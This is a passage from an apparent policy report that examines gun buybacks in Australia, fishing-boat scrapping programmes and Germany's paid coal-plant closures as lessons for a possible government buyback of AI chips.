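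In Western Australia, the number of guns surrendered was much closer to the fall in licensed guns. Six voluntary buybacks between February 2024 and January 2026 collected 83,764 guns, according to Government of Western Australia's *Buyback ends with more than 83,000 firearms surrendered* (2026). The number of licensed guns fell by 24% in two years, to about 272,000, which implies a fall of roughly 86,000. The Australian broadcaster ABC, as quoted by the American gun-rights magazine TheGunMag, reported that the buybacks cost A$64.3 million, which works out to about A$770 a gun.

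Western Australia was also limiting how many guns each person could own. An owner who was over the limit could not surrender a rifle and use the money to buy another, so replacement (r) was probably very low. The caps alone would have forced some owners to give up guns, so the buyback did not cause all of the removals. The state's figures leave out unlicensed guns.

### How the Australian stock grew back

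After the 1996–97 buyback, Australians could still buy permitted types of gun, and until recently most owners could have any number of them. Some bought replacements at once. Australia imported about 136,000 guns in 1996 and 1997 combined, against an average of 54,000 a year over the previous eight years. Shotgun imports in 1997 were more than double their earlier average, while imports of military-style guns fell from 16,710 in 1993 to 532. In total, Australia imported about 28,000 more guns over the two years than at the earlier rate, or some 4% of the number surrendered. Quick replacement was therefore small, even if the buyback caused the whole increase.

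Slow growth did much more to undo the reduction. From 1988 to 1997 Australia imported an average of 57,000 guns a year and made almost none for private buyers. If imports had continued at that rate and no gun had worn out, the 2.5 million guns of 1997 would have grown to about 4.1 million by early 2026. The Department of Home Affairs' *Record number of firearms in Australia show need for gun reform laws* gives the actual figure as 4,113,735. The match is partly luck, because the 1997 number is a survey estimate and some owners have since registered guns they already had, but it still shows that ordinary buying was enough to undo the reduction without a rush to replace the guns the government had taken. Growth in the register suggests that the stock returned to its 1996 level after fifteen to twenty years.

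Australia has fewer guns per person than before the buyback, which complicates the usual summary that the buyback failed to last. The number of guns per 100 people fell from about 17 before the buyback to about 15 now, as the population grew by more than 40%. Later collections also brought the number of guns removed above the headline figure. Philip Alpers estimates, in an essay in GunPolicy.org's literature library, that Australia collected and destroyed well over a million guns in all, about a third of the 1996 stock.

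The mix of guns also changed, because the ban on importing self-loading guns stayed in force and new purchases could not replace the ones removed. Thefts in South Australia give a rough idea of the effect. The number of guns stolen in the most tightly restricted category fell from 280 in 1996–97 to fewer than ten a year by the end of the decade, while thefts of ordinary rifles and shotguns rose from 266 to 330. The true fall was probably smaller, because some owners may have stopped reporting thefts of guns they were not allowed to own.

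Gun ownership also became more concentrated. In 2001 Australia had 764,518 licence holders and 2,165,170 registered guns, or 2.8 guns per holder. By early 2026 it had 929,741 licences and 4.4 guns per licence. The number of guns had almost doubled while the number of licences had risen by about a fifth, so most of the growth came from people who already owned several guns or went on to buy several.

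### The buyback after Bondi

On 14 December 2025 two gunmen killed 15 people at a Jewish festival on Bondi Beach in Sydney. One of them held a gun licence and had six guns. Within days the federal government announced a new national buyback and offered to split the cost equally with the states (Prime Minister of Australia, *Albanese Labor Government will establish a National Gun Buyback Scheme*).

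The 1996 agreement took two weeks and covered the whole country. By December 2026, only New South Wales and the Australian Capital Territory, which together have about 29% of Australia's registered guns, had joined the new buyback. The other states and territories had run their own schemes or ruled one out, according to Xinhua's *Almost 2,000 guns surrendered in 1st month of buyback scheme* (2026). The Australian Capital Territory held out for better terms, and Xinhua's *Australian capital joins gun buyback scheme* (2026) reports that the federal government ended up paying 75% of its costs.

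New South Wales had already capped gun ownership at four or ten per person, depending on the licence. Its buyback pays for guns above the cap and for types the state has reclassified. The Prime Minister of Australia's *NSW first to get national gun buyback underway* estimates that the changes affect up to 274,000 guns, about 24% of those registered in the state, and about 50,000 licence holders. The first phase, which opened on 2 November 2026, pays fixed prices, from A$450 for an air rifle to A$1,000 for a revolver or a centrefire rifle. A second phase, due in early 2027, will pay up to A$10,000 for guns worth more than A$3,000.

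In the first month, owners surrendered 1,949 guns and applied to hand in 8,946 more, together about 4% of the guns affected. A slow start was likely because the state had not settled who could keep extra guns shortly before the scheme opened, and people in several country towns cannot hand in guns until January (Crosby, 2026, *Gun buyback starts before rules are set*).

The design gives owners a reason to surrender their least useful guns, since someone with seven rifles and a limit of four chooses which three to give up. The price list also discourages owners from surrendering expensive guns. An owner with a rifle worth A$2,500 would get A$1,000 in the first phase and would not qualify for the second, so they could get more by selling it to a licensed buyer who was still under the limit. *None of them* (Perez, 2026) reports that Police Minister Yasmin Catley told a Sydney radio station she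 believed none of the guns surrendered so far would have been used in crime.

The number of guns in New South Wales was falling before the buyback opened. The Point's *The gun buyback can work, NSW shows us how*, published by a think tank that supports gun control, reports that this was the first decline since 2003 and that dealers' sales dropped from around 5,000 guns a month in 2025 to 2,000 a month in 2026. It attributes the drop to the new laws. Sporting Shooter's *NSW Firearms Registry data reveals for full horror of Minns' gun laws* (2026) attributes it to uncertainty about what the rules will be, in which case sales could recover once the rules are clear. The magazine also reports that applications for new licences rose from about 1,500 a month to almost 2,500. Some of that increase may come from households getting more members licensed, since a per-person limit lets them keep more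 guns that way.

### Effects on deaths and crime

Researchers disagree about whether removing guns in Australia saved lives. Reuter and Mouzos found that homicides kept falling along their earlier trend, and that gun suicides fell with no visible break in trend after the new laws. Australia had a mass murder with a gun in at least four of the six years before 1996, the year of the Port Arthur massacre, and none in the five years after. Reuter and Mouzos caution that such events are too rare to support much of a conclusion.

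Leigh and Neill (2010), in *Do Gun Buybacks Save Lives?*, compared Australian states and territories. Tasmanians surrendered about 6,400 guns per 100,000 people, compared with about 1,800 in the Australian Capital Territory, so any effect on deaths should be larger in Tasmania. Leigh and Neill estimated that the buyback cut gun suicides by almost 80%, with no significant change in deaths by other means. Their estimate for gun homicides was similar in size but much less certain. Australia has only eight states and territories, and the smaller ones have few gun deaths in any year, so a handful of them can strongly influence the results.

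American city gun buybacks appear to have had no effect on crime. Ferrazares, Sabia and Anderson (2021), in *Have U.S. Gun Buyback Programs Misfired?*, found no fall in gun crime after buybacks and could rule out a reduction of more than 1.3% in the following year. These schemes remove about 1% of a city's guns, so the result is unsurprising and gives little indication of what a much larger programme would do.

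### Guns and AI chips compared

Guns can last for fifty years or more, so few of those surrendered in Australia would have worn out soon. Removing them kept them out of the stock for decades, whereas a surrendered chip might have had only a few years left.

The larger difference is how fast the stocks grow. Australia's yearly gun imports amounted to 1% to 2% of its stock, so replacing the fifth that the buyback removed took fifteen years or more. If the installed base of AI chips is growing two- to threefold a year, new purchases would make up for a cut of the same size in two to four months.

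Most guns earn their owners no income, so a payment close to market value is usually enough to compensate them, and the Australian audit office found that most owners were satisfied with their payment. A chip in a data centre earns money every day, so its owner may lose far more by giving it up than its second-hand price.

A chip buyback would be easier to administer than a gun buyback because five companies own most AI chips. In an Australian survey, about 573,000 people said they had handed in a gun, and dealing with them one by one took up a large part of the budget. Collecting chips from five companies would cost little compared with the price of the chips. Chips in large data centres are also much easier to count than rifles in farmhouses, although smuggled chips and small clusters would leave some of the same uncertainty.

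The administrative lessons from guns apply more directly. A government would need to count the chips before announcing a price, since New Zealand could not work out afterwards how many guns it had started with. It would also need to decide in advance whether to pay for spare parts and illegally held chips. People repaired Queensland's "inoperable" guns, so a government would need to make sure that nobody could repair a disabled chip. Western Australia's results suggest that limiting what owners may hold matters at least as much as paying them.

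## Did paying to scrap fishing boats shrink fishing capacity?

Fishing boats are more like AI chips than guns are, because their owners earn money with them and keep replacing them with better ones. Governments in North America, Europe, Australia and East Asia have paid owners to give up boats or fishing permits, some repeatedly. British Columbia, for example, ran five salmon buybacks between 1970 and 2000.

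Most programmes removed the boats they paid for, but in many fisheries other boats then replaced part of the lost capacity. Reductions lasted mostly where the law also kept new boats out and gave owners a fixed share of the catch. Holland, Gudmundsson and Gates (1999), in *Do fishing vessel buyback programs work*, surveyed schemes around the world and found that their aims were usually similar but their designs varied widely. They found that better design improved results, but doubted that buybacks alone would do much to conserve fish.

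### Why governments buy boats

Nobody owns a fish in the open sea until someone catches it, so a boat owner who leaves fish for next year may lose them to a competitor. Each owner therefore has a reason to buy a bigger engine or a better net and catch the fish first. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Fishing*, a briefing for American legislators, this "race to fish" pushes capacity beyond what the stock can sustain unless there are enforceable limits on access or catch. In 1995 an official estimate put the European Union's excess fishing capacity at 40%.

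Boat owners are slow to leave fishing when profits fall, because a trawler is of little use for anything else. Squires, Joseph and Groves point out in *Buybacks in fisheries* that an owner with no other fishery to move to may sensibly keep fishing until the boat is nearly worn out. A payment can persuade that owner to stop sooner.

Governments have also used buybacks as disaster relief, an aim that can conflict with reducing capacity. GAO's *Commercial Fisheries* (2000) records the US Commerce Department's view that its New England and Washington State buybacks could have met their relief aims without reducing capacity. GAO replied that relief provided without regard to capacity leaves fishermen racing for fewer fish.

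### What the programmes bought

The main American figures come from GAO and from *Can vessel buybacks pay off*, Holland, Steiner and Warlick's 2017 study of the Pacific groundfish buyback. Groundfish are species that live near the sea floor, such as cod and sole.

| Programme | What the government bought | Share of the fleet's catch | Cost | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New England groundfish, 1995–98 | 79 boats and their permits | 19% | $24.4 million | Federal government |
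| Washington State salmon, 1995–96 | 436 permits, no boats | 24% (coast and Columbia River) | $9.3 million | Federal government |
| Washington State salmon, 1998 | 391 permits, no boats | 14% | $4.7 million | Federal and state governments |
| Bering Sea pollock, 1998 | 9 of 30 factory trawlers | 10% | $90.2 million | $15.2 million public money, $75 million loan to the industry |
| Pacific groundfish, 2003 | 91 boats and 239 permits | About 40%, excluding whiting | $46 million | $10 million public money, $36 million loan to the industry |

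The average price was about $310,000 for a New England boat, $500,000 for a Pacific groundfish boat with its permits and $10 million for a factory trawler, which processes its catch on board. According to *Lessons from Fisheries Buybacks*, the American fisheries service found it could buy a New England boat for roughly the boat's gross revenue for one year.

European governments have spent far more. The EU's fisheries fund for 2007–13 set aside €1.2 billion to adapt fleets, including by scrapping boats. Most countries paid by gross tonnage, a measure of a boat's enclosed volume, and typically offered €100,000 to €125,000 for a boat of 10 gross tons and €1.3 to €1.6 million for one of 500. After Brexit reduced the EU fleets' share of the catch in British waters, Ireland, France and the Netherlands paid for another round of scrapping.

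### Unused permits and reinvested payments

The New England buyback removed fewer than 5% of the fishery's 1,763 permits, so 62 idle boats could start fishing afterwards. Almost 700 of the 1,763 permits had produced no catch in 1996, and holders could keep them without fishing.

These boats replaced two thirds of the scrapped boats' potential capacity, judged by length, tonnage and horsepower, though they caught far less fish. In 1998 they landed about 1.5 million pounds of groundfish, a tenth of what the scrapped boats had caught. Most of the reduction in catch had therefore held until then, but enough boats were already active to reverse much of it if fishing improved.

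Some sellers also returned to fishing. GAO interviewed 54 of the 73 sellers in early 2000 and found that 12 had used the money to buy another fishing boat and 7 to buy gear for a boat they already owned. Eight sellers who returned to groundfish with replacement boats landed 1.5 million pounds in 1998, up from the 0.8 million pounds the same boats landed under their previous owners in 1996. Together, the returning sellers and the newly active boats reversed about 15% of the reduction in catch.

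Nearly half of the sellers GAO interviewed were still fishing for groundfish, and only two said they had sold because they had decided to retire. New England therefore does not fit well with the usual view that buybacks pay older owners who were leaving anyway. Three quarters of the sellers mentioned tightening fishing rules as a reason for selling.

### Better gear, and reductions on paper

The EU measured its fleets by tonnage and engine power. On both measures, the fleet of the 12 countries that were members in 1992 shrank by 29% between 1992 and 2008. The European Court of Auditors' *Have EU measures contributed to adapting the capacity of the fishing fleets* (2011) combined this with an official estimate that better technology raised a boat's ability to catch fish by about 3% a year. Over 16 years, that is a gain of about 60%, so the smaller fleet could catch about 14% more than the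 1992 fleet (1.6 × 0.71 ≈ 1.14).

The 14% increase is a rough estimate because it applies one rate of technical progress to every kind of boat and assumes that the oldest boats left first. But the European Commission (2013) accepted that tonnage and engine power do not capture technical progress. Some EU money may even have added to that progress. One British owner used a modernisation grant to replace a propeller, and the skipper told the auditors that the boat now went faster and caught more fish.

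Limits on one feature of a boat also push owners to improve another. Italy let an owner build a new trawler only after scrapping one at least 20% larger by tonnage. According to Squires and colleagues, the rule reduced the average trawler's tonnage but had less effect on its engine power, which the rule did not cover. The EU also set ceilings on national fleets, but they were far too high. By the end of 2009, member states could have added almost 200,000 gross tons of boats without exceeding them.

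A Danish scheme enlarged the fleet by 16%, from 5,742 to 6,639 tons, although officials credited it with a 43% reduction. Owners scrapped 34 boats, but the scheme required them to spend at least as much as they received on modernising boats or acquiring new ones, and they put money towards six new boats and four imported ones. Officials arrived at 43% by including 5,813 tons of unused rights to acquire boats in the starting total. French officials claimed to have removed 1,480 tons under two similar schemes, but 1,213 of those tons belonged to boats that other EU-funded schemes had already accepted.

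The European Court of Auditors checked ten scrapping payments each in France, Spain and England, and found that five of the thirty boats were already inactive. One French owner received almost €1.3 million for a boat that had been idle throughout 2007 because it needed a major refit. An English owner had already moved his licence to another of his boats, but on the authorities' advice he put it back on the old one for nine days to qualify for the payment. Four of the ten French boats, scrapped under schemes to protect cod, had landed almost no cod. The schemes required the right permit or a mixed catch, not evidence that the boat caught cod.

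### Boats that moved to other waters

Washington State bought salmon permits but let owners keep their boats, and in 1998 at least 229 of the sellers were still fishing in other states. The 49 in Oregon increased their salmon catch by more than 70% between 1994 and 1998. The 180 in Alaska caught less salmon but more than tripled their catch of other fish. Nine of the New England sellers GAO interviewed had switched mainly to lobster, which was already overfished in much of the region.

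Capacity stayed down within Washington State, but partly because salmon had become scarce and prices had fallen. Of the 1,530 permits left in 1998, 892 had no catch that year, so many boats could have returned if salmon had recovered.

A buyback in one country can also make room for another country's fleet. When Italy paid owners to stop using driftnets for swordfish, other countries caught more swordfish in the Mediterranean. Foreign fleets also expanded after Japan organised a buyback of tuna boats that fish the high seas with long baited lines, but Japan had more influence over them because it is the main market for sashimi-grade tuna, and a boat that cannot sell there struggles to make a profit. Squires and colleagues compare this with the North Pacific Fur Seal Treaty, which could deter outsiders from hunting seals because nearly all the skins went to London for processing.

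Some governments deliberately allowed fishing capacity to move abroad. The first EU programme let owners transfer a boat outside EU waters instead of scrapping it, and Norway allowed sales abroad. British Columbia tried to resell boats to recover some of its costs, but it could not sell many of them quickly. It paid to maintain the unsold boats, some of which lost value or sank.

### Where the reductions lasted

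The Bering Sea pollock buyback is the clearest success among the programmes GAO reviewed. A 1998 law removed nine factory trawlers and barred new ones except as replacements. The owners had to scrap eight of the nine, and the ninth could never again fish commercially in US waters. Owners of the remaining 21 trawlers then formed a cooperative, which divided a guaranteed allocation of pollock among its members. Members could not gain by racing one another, so they left four more trawlers idle in 1999 and still caught their full allocation.

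The Pacific groundfish fishery took longer to reach a similar arrangement. In 2003, the year of the buyback, regulators announced that any future shares of the catch would depend on catches up to that year. This control date kept owners from winning a bigger share by fishing harder afterward. Individual quotas began in 2011. Outside the whiting fishery, the number of active boats fell from 119 in 2009 to 83 in 2014 without another buyback, and the average boat's yearly profit after fixed costs rose from $26,800 to $58,400.

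These cases leave open how much the buybacks themselves contributed. Denmark's experience suggests that tradable catch rights can shrink a fleet substantially without them. Its fleet's tonnage fell by 27% between 2003 and 2009, mostly without scrapping aid, after the government let owners trade quotas. Owners of inefficient boats could sell their fishing rights to better-equipped owners and leave with the proceeds. The European auditors caution that Denmark's fisheries differ from the mixed fisheries in much of the EU, where one net brings up several species and individual quotas are harder to run.

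Groves and Squires argue in *Lessons from Fisheries Buybacks* that buybacks can make catch rights politically possible. Before the Pacific buyback, owners were struggling to pay their mortgages, and individual quotas would have been "unimaginable". Afterwards, a smaller and more profitable group was willing to discuss quotas. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on personal accounts, not on a comparison with similar fisheries that had no buyback.

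Some fishermen's organisations give buybacks more credit. The NFFO (2011), which represents fishermen in Britain, argued that scrapping schemes in five countries had contributed substantially to rebuilding fish stocks, and called their effect on North Sea cod and plaice "inarguable". Its members benefited from the payments. The EU was also cutting the permitted cod catch, so it is hard to tell how much of any recovery came from scrapping. American officials had the same difficulty estimating the New England buyback's effect on fish stocks.

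### Why the boats that stayed agreed to pay

When regulators limit the total catch, every boat that leaves frees up fish for the others, so the remaining owners have a reason to pay rivals to go. In the Pacific groundfish buyback, officials first held an auction to find out which boats would leave and how much of the catch they accounted for. The industry then voted to take on a $36 million loan, with more than 85% of votes in favour. When quotas began in 2011, the remaining owners received the shares that would have gone to the departed boats, including about 40% of the quota for sablefish and petrale sole.

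Groundfish boats owed $28.4 million of the loan, at 6.97% interest over 30 years, and repaid it through a 5% fee on their sales. The rest fell on crab and shrimp boats. Interest built up before the fee began, so by 2011 a level payment of about $2.9 million a year would have been needed to clear the groundfish debt on time. Holland and colleagues estimated what the extra quota was worth each year from 2011 to 2014:

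- about $5.3 million, if they subtracted only running costs such as fuel and wages;
- about $2.4 million, if they also subtracted fixed costs such as equipment and maintenance;
- about $4.1 million, judging by the prices at which owners sold their annual quota to each other.

They conclude that the buyback probably paid for itself once quotas were in place, because fixed costs rose less than proportionally with the extra fish. They did not estimate what would have happened without it. The costs and benefits also fell on different people. Whiting boats paid almost $1.9 million a year in fees, while the extra whiting quota was worth about $0.6 million. The extra quota was small because the buyback had removed few whiting boats.

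Boat owners in other fisheries have also paid competitors to leave. In 2005, Bering Sea crab boat owners borrowed $97 million to buy out 25 competing boats. In the early 1980s, Japanese tuna boat owners compensated the owners of 169 boats that withdrew, mostly with government loans. The Pacific whiting fishery managed without a buyback programme. When regulators limited entry in 1994, ten factory ships did not qualify for permits, so their owners bought permits from smaller boats, an average of 11 per ship, for about $1.5 million per ship.

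Public money can discourage boat owners from funding their own buybacks. In Norway, owners reportedly had a preliminary plan to do so but dropped it when they learned that the government was willing to pay. Clark, Munro and Sumaila add that owners who expect a subsidised buyback may buy more boats beforehand.

### Permits, gear and rivals in AI

The closest equivalent of a fishing permit would be a licence to run AI chips. No general licence of this kind exists, so a chip buyback today would resemble a buyback in a fishery that anyone can enter. If governments created licences and gave them to everyone who owned chips, they could repeat New England's mistake. Many of the chips already sold are not yet running, and many others run recommender systems. Owners could start using these chips to train AI models after other companies had surrendered theirs. Basing licences on recorded use before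 a fixed date, as the Pacific fishery did with catches, would reduce this risk.

Faster chips and more efficient software are the AI equivalent of better fishing gear, but AI hardware improves much faster. At 3% a year, fishing technology would take nearly 12 years to make up for a 29% cut in the fleet. Li's estimates for Epoch AI imply that the world's capacity for agentic inference per H100-equivalent grew by almost 80% in a year. At that rate, the remaining chips would make up for a 29% cut in about seven months, even before software improvements or new purchases. The rate covers only one kind of work over one year, and gains in training may be slower. Still, a limit set in H100-equivalents would have to tighten regularly, and chip designers could respond as Italian trawler owners did, by improving features the limit doesn't count, such as memory.

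Chip owners would also expect a higher price than fishermen did. Many New England boat owners sold when tighter rules were already reducing what their boats could earn, whereas demand for AI computing is still growing.

An AI company that buys chips mainly because its competitors do could gain from a limit that binds all of them, much as the pollock cooperative's members gained by leaving trawlers idle. But it would not have the same reason to pay for a buyback. The owners who stayed in the Pacific fishery were willing to pay because they received the quota of the boats that left. The buyback reduced the number of boats but did not lower the limit on the total catch.

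Chip owners who stayed would also have a reason to help fund a buyback if they inherited the computing allowances of those who left, but then the total allowed would stay the same. Cancelling those allowances would lower the total but remove that reason to contribute. Companies that rent out chips might still gain from higher prices, provided that nobody could bring in new chips to meet the demand. Their customers would pay those higher prices, and companies that use most of their chips themselves would gain little. A buyback meant to shrink total computing would therefore probably need much more public money than the Pacific fishing buyback, where taxpayers put up less than a quarter of the cost.

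## What did governments get when they paid coal plants to close?

Most coal plants, like most AI data centres but unlike most fishing boats, belong to a few large companies with lawyers and forecasters who can work out what each one is worth. Several governments have paid such companies to close coal plants early. Germany has gone furthest, and Srivastav and Zaehringer note that as of 2024 it was the only country to have done this through auctions.

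Germany paid the owners of hard coal plants about €750 million to close them. It also promised up to €4.35 billion to two companies that burn lignite, a soft brown coal. Most of the early closures happened on time. But when Russia cut its gas deliveries in 2022, the government let owners bring back 40% of the hard coal capacity it had paid them to close.

### How the 2020 coal law worked

In 2018 the German government appointed a panel from industry, trade unions, environmental groups, research and the coal regions to plan the end of coal power. The panel recommended paying coal owners. *Coal Phase-Out in Germany* (Scott, Ngo Thuy and colleagues, 2022) explains that the panel wanted to avoid a repeat of the nuclear phase-out, which ended in settlements of more than €2.4 billion with the nuclear companies.

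Germany's parliament passed the coal law in July 2020. Coal capacity had to fall from about 40 gigawatts (GW) to 30 GW by the end of 2022, 17 GW by 2030 and zero by 2038. The law also banned new coal plants but let Uniper's Datteln 4, which had opened that May, keep running. Large lignite plants got individual closing dates. The Bundesnetzagentur, the federal agency that regulates electricity networks, sets out the procedure for hard coal plants and small lignite plants in *End of coal power as part of the energy transition* (2021).

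1. The agency announced how many megawatts (MW) it wanted to close, and owners submitted sealed bids stating a price per megawatt. The law set a maximum price for each round.
2. If owners offered more than the agency wanted, it divided each bid by the plant's past yearly carbon dioxide emissions per megawatt and accepted the lowest results first. Each winner received the price it had bid.
3. Winners had to stop burning coal by a fixed date. If network operators considered a plant essential, it went into a reserve, where it could not sell electricity but stayed ready for emergencies.
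4. For closures due from 2024 onwards, if owners offered too little, the agency ordered the oldest remaining plants to stop burning coal, without payment. From 2027 it would use only these unpaid orders.

The maximum price fell from €165,000 per megawatt in the first round to €89,000 in the last. Owners who waited risked a lower payment and eventually none, so operators were ready to bid low, according to Business Recorder's *Germany awards second round of permits to close hard coal plants*. But orders to close without payment went to the oldest plants first, so the owner of a young plant could ignore several auctions at little risk.

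### Seven auctions

The European Commission, which must approve large subsidies by member states, cleared the auctions in November 2020. It reasoned that competition between owners would keep payments to the minimum needed, as PubAffairs Bruxelles reports. Competition was strong in only some rounds.

| Result | MW wanted | MW bought | Maximum price per MW | Accepted bids per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
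| December 2020 | 4,000 | 4,788 | €165,000 | €6,047 to €150,000 |
| April 2021 | 1,500 | 1,514 | €155,000 | €0 to €59,000 |
| July 2021 | 2,481 | 2,133 | €155,000 | €0 to €155,000 |
| December 2021 | 433 | 532 | €116,000 | €75,000 to €116,000 |
| May 2022 | 1,223 | 1,016 | €107,000 | €0 to €107,000 |
| October 2022 | 699 | 472 | €98,000 | €98,000 |
| August 2023 | 542 | 280 | €89,000 | €45,000 to €85,200 |

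The first two rounds went well for taxpayers. Owners offered more capacity than the government wanted to close, and in the second round no winner got more than €59,000 per megawatt, well under half the maximum. In the third, owners offered too little capacity, so every bidder won, including those who had asked for the maximum. The average price was €102,799 per megawatt, according to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Results of third coal phase-out tendering process* (2021), about 55% more than in the first round.

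Four of the seven rounds attracted too few bids. Frontier Economics' *How (not) to auction the phase-out of coal* attributes this to maximum prices that Parliament had fixed in 2020, before electricity prices soared. Owners who now expected high profits either stayed away or bid the maximum, so the government could no longer learn from the bids what closing would cost them. The sixth round drew only one eligible bid, and TXF's *Germany holds sixth coal-exit tender* (2022) reports that the bidder received the maximum price.

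In the last round, owners offered only 280 of the 542 MW wanted, so the Bundesnetzagentur made up the shortfall with an unpaid order. It told the power company EnBW to stop burning coal at a unit of nearly 780 MW, which took the round to almost twice its target. The agency's *Results of final coal phase-out tendering process* (2023) lists 41 winning plants with 10.7 GW, and three more with 1.4 GW that had to stop without payment. Frontier Economics objects that age is a poor guide to which plants should close, because an old plant may supply heat to a town and be costly to replace.

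Germany's coal phase-out auctions were cheap overall. The first five rounds cost about €700 million, according to a study by Tiedemann and Müller-Hansen reported in the Hertie School's *Coal phase-out auctions have cost Germany only about 700 million euros* (2023). The last two rounds added roughly €65 million, and the average across all seven was around €70,000 per megawatt.

### Why a five-year-old plant won

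Two of the winning units in the first round were at Moorburg in Hamburg, a plant that the Swedish state company Vattenfall had opened in 2015. Enerdata's *Germany awards 4.8 GW of contracts for early coal-fired plant closure* lists them at 800 MW each, which together is a third of the capacity the government bought in that round. RWE's Westfalen E, which had opened in 2014, also won.

The agency ranked bids by price per tonne of annual carbon dioxide emissions, which helped modern plants that ran for many hours. Suppose a modern plant runs 6,000 hours a year and emits 0.75 tonnes per megawatt-hour, or 4,500 tonnes a year per megawatt of capacity. An old plant that runs 2,000 hours and emits 0.95 tonnes per megawatt-hour emits only 1,900. If the modern plant bids €90,000 per megawatt and the old one €50,000, their bids work out to €20 and about €26 per tonne. The modern plant wins despite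 its higher bid and lower emissions per megawatt-hour.

Srivastav and Zaehringer consider this a design error, because the old plants are worse for the climate per unit of electricity. The rule did steer money towards heavily used plants, but other plants, including some older coal plants, had to replace the electricity they had produced. Tiedemann and Müller-Hansen found that this raised the remaining coal plants' emissions per unit of electricity by 2%.

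Moorburg's prospects explain Vattenfall's willingness to sell better than the plant's age does. The plant had cost about €3 billion to build, but at the highest price accepted in the round, Vattenfall would have received only €240 million for it. The construction money was already spent, so the lowest price Vattenfall would accept depended on the plant's future profits, which looked poor. German electricity averaged only €30.50 per megawatt-hour in 2020, and Vattenfall had written down the plant's value that summer, before the auction.

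### How many would have closed anyway?

In three of the seven rounds, at least one winner bid zero, which suggests that the owner already planned to stop burning coal by the closing date. Some winners kept their sites running on another fuel. Two small industrial plants did this in the fourth round, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Germany chooses three more coal plants to go offline by 2023*, so the government reduced coal burning there but not generating capacity.

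The timetable of the first round also favoured owners who were about to close. Winners had only one month between the award and the end of operations, and few companies can wind down a power station that fast unless they have already prepared to. Scott and colleagues think the prospect of payment led some owners to keep loss-making plants open until they could sell them.

The unpaid orders help somewhat in judging how the money affected the remaining plants. An old plant was near the front of the queue for an unpaid order, so paying its owner in 2021 brought its closure forward by a few years at most. Clean Energy Wire's *Germany continues coal exit auctions amid energy crisis* reports that Volkswagen's Heizkraftwerk West, which the agency closed without payment after the sixth round, was due to shut early anyway. A plant like Moorburg could have run well into the 2030s if prices had recovered,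 so paying to close it removed more years of possible use.

The average price of electricity on the German market rose from €30.50 per megawatt-hour in 2020 to €96.80 in 2021 and €235.40 in 2022. An evaluator estimating how many plants were about to close would therefore have found far more in 2020 than in 2022. The government paid 2020 prices for the early closures, which looked generous at the time but low two years later.

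### What RWE and LEAG negotiated

Germany negotiated a closing date for each of its large lignite units instead of holding an auction, with €2.6 billion for RWE and €1.75 billion for LEAG. In return, the companies gave up their right to challenge the closures in court. The two companies owned 90% of lignite capacity when the phase-out began, so an auction would have had too little competition. Lignite also contains too little energy to be worth transporting far, so each plant depends on a nearby mine. Closing one plant therefore changes the plans for the mine and for every other plant the mine supplies.

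The RWE units on the schedule total about 8.8 GW, so RWE will receive about €295,000 per megawatt, roughly four times the auction average. The figures are not fully comparable. Lignite plants are cheap to run and RWE's payment also has to cover mines, but most of its units had years of notice, while the hard coal winners usually had between one month and two and a half years.

The European Commission's *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/2418* (2024) shows how hard it was to check the price. Germany's first calculation of RWE's lost profits assumed that plants could run for up to 70 years, counted profits as far ahead as 2061 in some cases, and used fuel and carbon price projections from 2018. The Commission doubted all of this and opened an investigation in March 2021. In December 2022 Germany submitted a new calculation that covered only the nine units due to close by March 2025 and counted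 profits only until the end of 2026. Eight of the nine had lost profits, with a total present value of €2.2 billion. RWE's payment, due in yearly instalments until 2029, had a present value of €1.7 billion. The Commission accepted the new calculation and approved the payment in December 2023.

The new calculation used traded electricity prices from shortly before each closure or, for later closures, from autumn 2022, at the height of the energy crisis. RWE and the government had agreed on €2.6 billion well before then. The approval therefore shows that RWE gave up more than it received, given what later happened to prices, but it is weak evidence of whether the government bargained well. Environmental groups and smaller power companies argued that many of the plants would have closed without any payment. The Commission found that 14 of RWE's 16 units would have been fully written off in the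 company's books by the time they closed, and that German law would not have required compensation. RWE put its losses at €8.7 billion.

LEAG's agreement handles the uncertainty better. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission approves up to €1.75 billion German measure to support LEAG*, the company first receives money for fixed costs, such as payments to workers and extra spending on restoring the mines. The government will calculate lost profits by formula only when each plant closes, in 2028, 2029, 2035 and 2038 (Clean Energy Wire, *EU clears €1.75 billion in compensation for early coal plant closures*). It should owe little for lost profits if lignite is losing money by 2035, but will owe more if prices are high, up to the limit of €1.75 billion.

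### The plants that came back

Owners who won an auction had to stop burning coal but did not have to demolish their plants. Many plants stood intact, and some were in the grid reserve. When gas became scarce in 2022, Parliament changed the law and let them sell electricity again. Mehrum, a 690 MW plant that had won in the second round, returned in August. By 9 January 2023, owners had declared that 12 units with a combined 4,166 MW would return, 40% of the capacity the government had bought in the first six rounds.

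The permission was extended once and ran out at the end of March 2024. Restarting the plants had required only a new law from the government and coal and staff from the owners, and plants were running again within months. Vattenfall ruled out restarting Moorburg, and demolition crews brought down the plant's chimneys in November 2024.

German officials had good reason to be glad they had not demolished more plants, and Srivastav and Zaehringer recommend keeping some flexibility in such schemes for this kind of emergency. A government trying to keep a technology out of use would see that flexibility as a weakness. AI chips that were stored in a warehouse or merely switched off could be brought back into use, like the coal plants in the grid reserve.

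RWE's lignite closing dates also changed, but in a deal that favoured the government. RWE kept two units at Neurath, about 1.2 GW together, running for 15 months past their closing date. In exchange, it agreed to close three newer units, about 3 GW together, in March 2030 instead of December 2038, for no additional money. Germany gave up about 1.5 gigawatt-years of closure and gained almost 27. It kept the option of holding the three newer units in reserve until 2033, which could reduce that gain.

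### Closed plants and the emissions they leave behind

Even a permanent closure may not reduce total emissions. Power stations and large factories in the European Union have to hold an allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit, and the EU fixes the number of allowances. When a coal plant closes, its owner no longer needs allowances for it. The price of allowances falls, other companies buy the spare ones, and in time they can emit as much as the closed plant would have. Economists call this the waterbed effect, because pressing down on one part of a waterbed raises another. In the formula for net removal, leakage (l) would be close to 1.

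Germany responded by cancelling emissions allowances. According to Frontier Economics, the government estimates each year how much carbon dioxide the closures avoided, subtracts the allowances that an EU reserve mechanism has already withdrawn from the market, and reduces its auctions by the difference. This can work because it lowers the fixed total of allowances, which the closures alone do not. But the government has to estimate what the closed plants would have emitted and must keep cancelling allowances for years. The plants that returned in 2022 complicated this further. Frontier Economics suggested still cancelling the allowances as originally planned, so that other companies would have to cut emissions to make up for the returning plants.

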